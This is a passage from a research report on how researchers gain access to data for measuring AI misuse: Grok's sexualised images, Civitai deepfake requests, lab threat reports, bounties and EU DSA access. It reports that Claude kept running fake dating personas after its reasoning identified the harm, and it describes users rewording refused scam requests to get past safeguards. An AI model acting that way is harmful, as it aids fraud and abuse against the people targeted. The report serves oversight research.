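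An intermediary without legal powers is much weaker. Social Science One relied on Facebook's cooperation, and researchers waited almost two years for data. The coordinators under Article 40 have legal powers and already do part of this job, but they had approved no applications by mid-September 2026. An intermediary could also become a tool of the government that appoints it. Fixed terms for its board, funding from several sources and published reasons for each refusal would reduce that risk.

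Even a powerful intermediary can request only the records it knows about. Wagner therefore wants legal protection for researchers inside the companies, so that they can share more data and speak more openly about how their platforms work. With that protection, a Meta employee could have told the election team about the other network data before the paper was finished.

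## Which kinds of access have produced usable findings

A finding is usable if it is valid, checkable, timely and actionable. Having generous access and no conflict of interest does not guarantee that a researcher will produce one. A finding is valid if the study measured what it claims to have measured, with an error too small to change the conclusion. It is checkable if someone outside the team can repeat the work or inspect the evidence. It is timely if it arrives while the model or service still behaves as it did during the study. It is actionable if a particular company, regulator or police force could read it and know what to do next.

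A report that a chatbot "often" writes investment scams would fail the last test. A lab could act on a report that its newest model wrote 120 of the 200 scam letters on a published list, and anyone with an account could check the result. The tests can also conflict. Publishing every abusive image a team collected makes its work easier to check but exposes the victims again. If a team spends a year on peer review, its paper may end up describing a model that the developer has withdrawn.

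### Counting Grok's images

Some of the quickest findings came from researchers who did not need a company's permission. Grok's account on X posts its images in public, so outsiders could collect them when users began asking it to undress people in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

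Several teams estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised. In *Grok Unleashed*, written for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used a model to label 20,000 images. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives a count by Genevieve Oh, who studies social media and deepfakes. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times used two models to analyse 525,000 images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000.

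| Who counted | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% of images |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |
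| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including people in swimwear | 65%, or 3 million over 11 days |

Sampling error is too small to explain the differences between the percentages, since a random sample of 20,000 is accurate to within about 0.7 points. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Conger and colleagues counted only women. In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, so about 43% of all the images showed women dressed that way, which is close to the newspaper's 41%. Oh's figure also fits reasonably well, because 1.8 million images in nine days is about 8,300 an hour.

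The agreement between these counts is good evidence of the scale of the problem, but none of them measures consent. Some of the totals could include pictures of an invented woman in a bikini, or of a user who asked to see himself in swimming trunks. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the people who mentioned Grok in a reply were replying to someone else's post. That suggests many of the people in the pictures had not consented, although the figure covers questions to Grok as well as requests for images.

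The estimates for children are less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found only 30 images of girls and young women in minimal attire in a sample of the same size. The results do not necessarily conflict, because Bouchaud's sample ended on 1 January, just as requests surged, and the two studies used different definitions.

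All these counts relied on software to label images. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand, a sample that can confirm a figure of 53% only to within about ten percentage points. Conger and colleagues also reviewed a selection but did not give its size.

Another team could repeat much of the work. The newspaper obtained its data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and others could presumably buy the same data. Bouchaud documented the most harmful images but rightly did not publish them, so readers have to trust the description. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes a better way to have such evidence checked. The group sent later images of people it suspected were minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French trusted flagger.

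### Did the Grok studies change anything?

Bouchaud collected the data on 2 January, and AI Forensics published the report on 5 January. Bloomberg published Oh's count on 7 January. On 8 January, X limited image generation by the @grok account to paying users, and the following week it announced that the account would no longer show real people in revealing clothes. Victims and governments were already protesting, so nobody can say how much the early studies contributed. The estimates from the New York Times and the Center came out on 22 January, too late to have caused either restriction.

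AI Forensics then found that by 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to less than 10%. This is unusually good evidence that a company's changes worked, because the same group had measured the problem beforehand. It does not show which change worked. Paying users may also request different kinds of images than other users do.

The improvement was also limited to X. AI Forensics and the magazine Wired found that Grok's own website and app would still make far more explicit images, including full nudity. Researchers could test the website and app but not count what other people made there, because the results were private. A count based on X alone would have missed images made by anyone who moved to the app.

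The Centre for Information Resilience, a group that investigates online abuse, looked for the people responsible. Its report *Grok’d* found that prolific users accounted for a substantial part of the abuse in data from 7 January. The group also found full or partial location data for 20 of the worst repeat offenders. Police could act on this data more easily than on an estimate of 3 million images, although a location alone does not identify the person behind an account.

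Working without X's help carried some risk. Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over an earlier study that used data from X. Conger and colleagues note that a court had dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending when the Grok estimates came out. xAI did not engage with the Center's findings. SpaceDaily reports that it answered a news agency's questions with an automated message that read "Legacy Media Lies".

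### Requests for deepfakes on Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share image models that anyone can download and run, so much of the models' use doesn't appear in AI labs' records. Users can also post "bounties", which are paid requests for an image or a model. (These are different from the bounties that labs pay for safety flaws.) Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025.

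Of these, 323 were for deepfakes of real people, and 289 of the targets were women. About 62% of all the requests were for LoRAs rather than finished pictures. LoRAs are small add-ons that steer an existing model towards something, such as one person's face. Someone who receives a LoRA can make any number of images without posting another request.

Civitai banned requests for depictions of real people in August 2024, but users kept making them. The site's notice for such requests, which said that only "worksafe" images were allowed, appeared on 86% of the non-explicit deepfake requests but on only 14 of the 24 explicit ones.

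The count of explicit deepfake requests is probably too low, because the safeguards on GPT-4.1 made it harder to study the misuse of other models. The team used GPT-4.1 to sort the requests, and it refused to process the most explicit pictures. For requests that Civitai had rated as explicit, the team therefore gave GPT-4.1 only the title and description, so it would have missed a request that identified its target only in a picture.

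These data may also make Civitai's enforcement look worse than it was. Ghosh and colleagues could collect only requests that were still public, so any that Civitai had deleted would be missing.

The study is easier to check than the Grok counts because the team published its code and data. The public dataset contains only what others need to redraw the charts, so anyone checking the labels would have to collect the requests again. One person made all the final decisions about which requests targeted real people, to spare others from seeing the material.

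The study's main weakness is that its data ended about a year before publication. In May 2025, Civitai extended its stricter rule from bounties to the whole site. The findings cannot show whether that worked, but later researchers can use them as a baseline. A fifth of the users who requested deepfakes posted 56% of the deepfake requests, so Civitai could cover a large share by reviewing frequent requesters first.

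### What labs publish about the criminals they catch

Labs can describe how a criminal uses a chatbot before anything appears in public, which neither of these methods reveals. For each case, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) explains who was probably behind a set of banned accounts, what they did and what effect it had. It illustrates the cases with screenshots and translated extracts, often partly redacted.

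In one case, scammers ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. They used ChatGPT manually to write some messages and OpenAI's API to automate others. They also had ChatGPT write daily reports that estimated each victim's final payment. OpenAI says the operation was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". But its main evidence was what the scammers had typed. It could not verify their claims, and scam workers may well exaggerate when they report to a supervisor.

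The evidence is stronger when it matches something outside OpenAI's records. In another case, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money that people had lost to fraud. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had issued public warnings about the scam. The warnings confirm that the scam existed, but not that the scammers used ChatGPT.

OpenAI can also match a prompt with the audience its output reached. One user linked to a Russian network generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Anyone could have compared the views, but only OpenAI knew that the posts came from the same prompt. It reasonably concluded that the size of the account mattered more than the use of AI to write the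 text.

A case involving Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, shows why refusals are a poor measure of prevention. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models. A researcher who looked only at refusals would have counted this as a success for the safeguards.

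### Who can check a threat report

Labs share more with other companies and the authorities than with researchers. Meta gave OpenAI the lead for one of the cases in the February report. After the Cambodian scam investigation, OpenAI shared technical indicators with industry partners and the authorities but did not list them in its public account of the case.

Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, criticised Anthropic for including no indicators in its November 2025 report on an AI-assisted spying campaign. Indicators are traces, such as web addresses, that help others recognise the same operation. According to CyberScoop, outsiders also had little means of validating the report.

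Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a company that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. It published the operation's web addresses and the technical names of some apps, which outside investigators can look up. It gave other details only to Apple and Google, which run the app stores.

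The report also includes an embarrassing result, which shows that Anthropic did not publish only flattering cases. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the conversations Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, its written reasoning identified the harm, but it continued anyway.

Outsiders still cannot check the private conversations, which contain the most important evidence. They can confirm that a web address existed or that a post appeared, but not who wrote the prompt or how many similar accounts the lab missed. Microsoft had independently described a hacking method that appears in one of Anthropic's spying cases, which supports that part of Anthropic's report. Nobody outside the labs appears to have published a full check of any of these cases against the original records.

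The cases also cannot show how common misuse is. Anthropic says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found.

Sometimes a lab has a direct stake in its findings. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) accused accounts probably run from China of stirring up opposition to data centres. It linked one of the campaigns to posts claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, a claim it called "entirely false". CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the findings, points out that OpenAI wants to build data centres and "is not a neutral party". OpenAI did say that the campaigns had attracted little attention and that the public debate was genuine. But only an outside expert could credibly settle whether a data breach had happened.

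### Tests, lab programmes and bounties

Researchers using ordinary accounts have produced the clearest evidence about whether someone can misuse a model. Squire's simulated sales and the phishing tests by Heiding and Lermen each used a known set of prompts and recorded what the models did. Such tests are easy to repeat, but the results apply only to the model versions tested.

Researchers usually have difficulty telling whether a test led to a fix, because a lab may change a model for many reasons at once. Grok is a partial exception. After X announced its restrictions, Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Testing after a fix is as useful as testing before it, because a company's announcement does not show whether the fix works.

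Lab programmes have produced fewer findings about misuse than their number would suggest. None of them, including Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, appears to have led to a published estimate of how often people use a chatbot for investment scams.

Bounties are even harder to judge, because their purpose is to get a flaw fixed. OpenAI's contest for GPT-5 put the findings under a non-disclosure agreement, so a company may have fixed a serious flaw without outsiders learning about it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' bounty and disclosure policies, makes a related point about a public database of AI incidents: press coverage favours visible incidents such as misinformation, while companies may quietly fix technical flaws. The lack of published results is therefore weak evidence that bounties fail.

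A successful bounty report also does not show that the person who sent it meant well. Anthropic describes a criminal who claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies while breaking into their systems and extorting them. The bounty can still be worth paying, because the company learns about the flaw, but a successful report does not replace vetting people before giving them deeper access.

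### Routes with little or nothing to show yet

Article 40(4) of the DSA has not yet produced a published finding about misuse. National coordinators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026, and no study published since then appears to have used data from this route. It may still produce the most valuable evidence, but so far that judgement is based on what the law permits.

Article 40(12), which covers public data, has produced some early results. AlgorithmWatch wanted to detect accounts and apps that promote "nudify" tools, which undress people in photographs. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that Apple and Google gave the group access to app store data fairly easily, and that the group's first tests suggested the most obvious tools were hard to find there. Meta granted access under burdensome rules, some of which made it harder to report harmful content.

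X refused a request that AlgorithmWatch made in June 2025, claiming that the group had not shown a link to systemic risks in the EU. X had rejected many other applications in the same words. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later emailed X's staff, but got no answer. Six months afterwards, users were using X's own chatbot to digitally undress people. The proposed research concerned the same harm on the same platform, though it would not necessarily have prevented it.

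No published misuse study can clearly be credited to a safe harbour either, partly because when one works, the researcher finishes the study and keeps the account, and readers may never know that the protection made a difference. The British defence for tests involving child abuse images cannot have produced any findings, because no tester is authorised to use it.

### Comparing the results

| Route | What it has answered | Time taken | Can others check it? | Known effect |
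|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting public images (Grok) | What a model's public output contains | From a day or two to about two weeks after the data ended | Largely, except for withheld or deleted images | X restricted the tool, partly under wider pressure; a later count measured the drop |
| Collecting public requests (Civitai) | What people ask others to make | About a year after the data ended | Yes for the charts; checking labels requires new data | None known |
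| Labs' threat reports | How criminals use a model | Often months | Only the traces outside the lab | Banned accounts; leads for other companies and the authorities |
| Tests through ordinary accounts | Whether a model can be misused | Short for the test itself | Yes, if the prompts and model version are available | Hard to trace |
| Lab programmes | How people use a model in general; no scam rate | Months | Not against the original conversations | None known for scams |
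| Bounties | Whether a particular flaw exists | Varies | Often not, because of confidentiality | Fixes that may never become public |
| Trusted flaggers | Which illegal content appears on a platform | About three days for Meta to decide on Debunk.org's reports | Partly | Removal of 26,255 Facebook pages in Debunk.org's case |
| Article 40(12) | Whether obvious nudify apps appear in app stores (early tests) | Varies by company; X refused | Yes, for researchers who also get access | A fine for X, for obstructing researchers |
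| Article 40(4) | Nothing published on misuse | No data after almost 11 months | Not yet applicable | None |

The table is not a controlled comparison, so it cannot rank the kinds of access. Researchers have been testing chatbots for years, while the portal for Article 40(4) opened only in October 2025. The topics also differ in difficulty. Anyone could see Grok's images on X, and software can recognise a bikini more easily than a fraudulent investment. The same teams could not have counted scam messages in private chats, because they had no way to collect them.

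Funding also matters. AI Forensics has core grants from several foundations, so it could start work on Grok over the New Year holiday without first applying for money. A university team with a grant for one project might not have been able to.

Unpublished failures distort the comparison further. Goanta and Iamnitchi published a description of their rejected application, but most researchers have little reason to do so. Someone who loses an account halfway through a test, or collects posts that turn out to be useless, may start another project without reporting the failure. The successful Grok studies therefore show that collecting public data can work quickly when the output is public and the harm is easy to recognise, but they are not evidence that it usually works.

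### Combining routes for the scam question

No single route can show how often people use a chatbot to write investment scams and whether its safeguards stop them. A study of ChatGPT could combine four kinds of evidence:

1. The researchers send a fixed list of scam requests from ordinary accounts, record the model version, and repeat the test each month. This gives the refusal rate and shows whether it changes.
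2. OpenAI has a detector search a random sample of conversations. Vetted researchers read some of the flagged and unflagged chats in a secure environment, so that they can correct the detector's mistakes and estimate prevalence.
3. Still in the secure environment, the researchers follow what each suspected scammer did after a refusal.
4. Fraud charities collect scam messages from victims and ask OpenAI whether its records contain the same text. This connects some of the conversations to real losses.

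The first step requires no special permission, although a safe harbour would protect the accounts. The second and third need either OpenAI's agreement or a successful application under Article 40(4). Researchers can apply once ChatGPT's new duties begin in January 2027, and the application would have to cover ordinary chat as well as web search. The fourth would require OpenAI to accept reports from charities.

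The third step is easy to overlook, but it largely determines the answer. Suppose that 500 accounts ask ChatGPT for an investment scam in one month and it refuses the first request from 400 of them. The refusal rate for first requests is 80%. If 250 of those 400 users then reword the request and get a usable message, the safeguards have stopped only 150 of the 500 accounts, or 30%. (These numbers are invented.)

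Even those 150 users may have gone to another chatbot or a downloadable model. The researchers could look for signs of this by comparing the results over time. If ChatGPT stopped more scammers and fewer of the victims' messages matched its records, but victims reported as many scams as before, the scammers had probably changed tools. The charities would have to send the same messages to other labs to find out where the scammers went, and messages written with a downloadable model would not match any lab's records.
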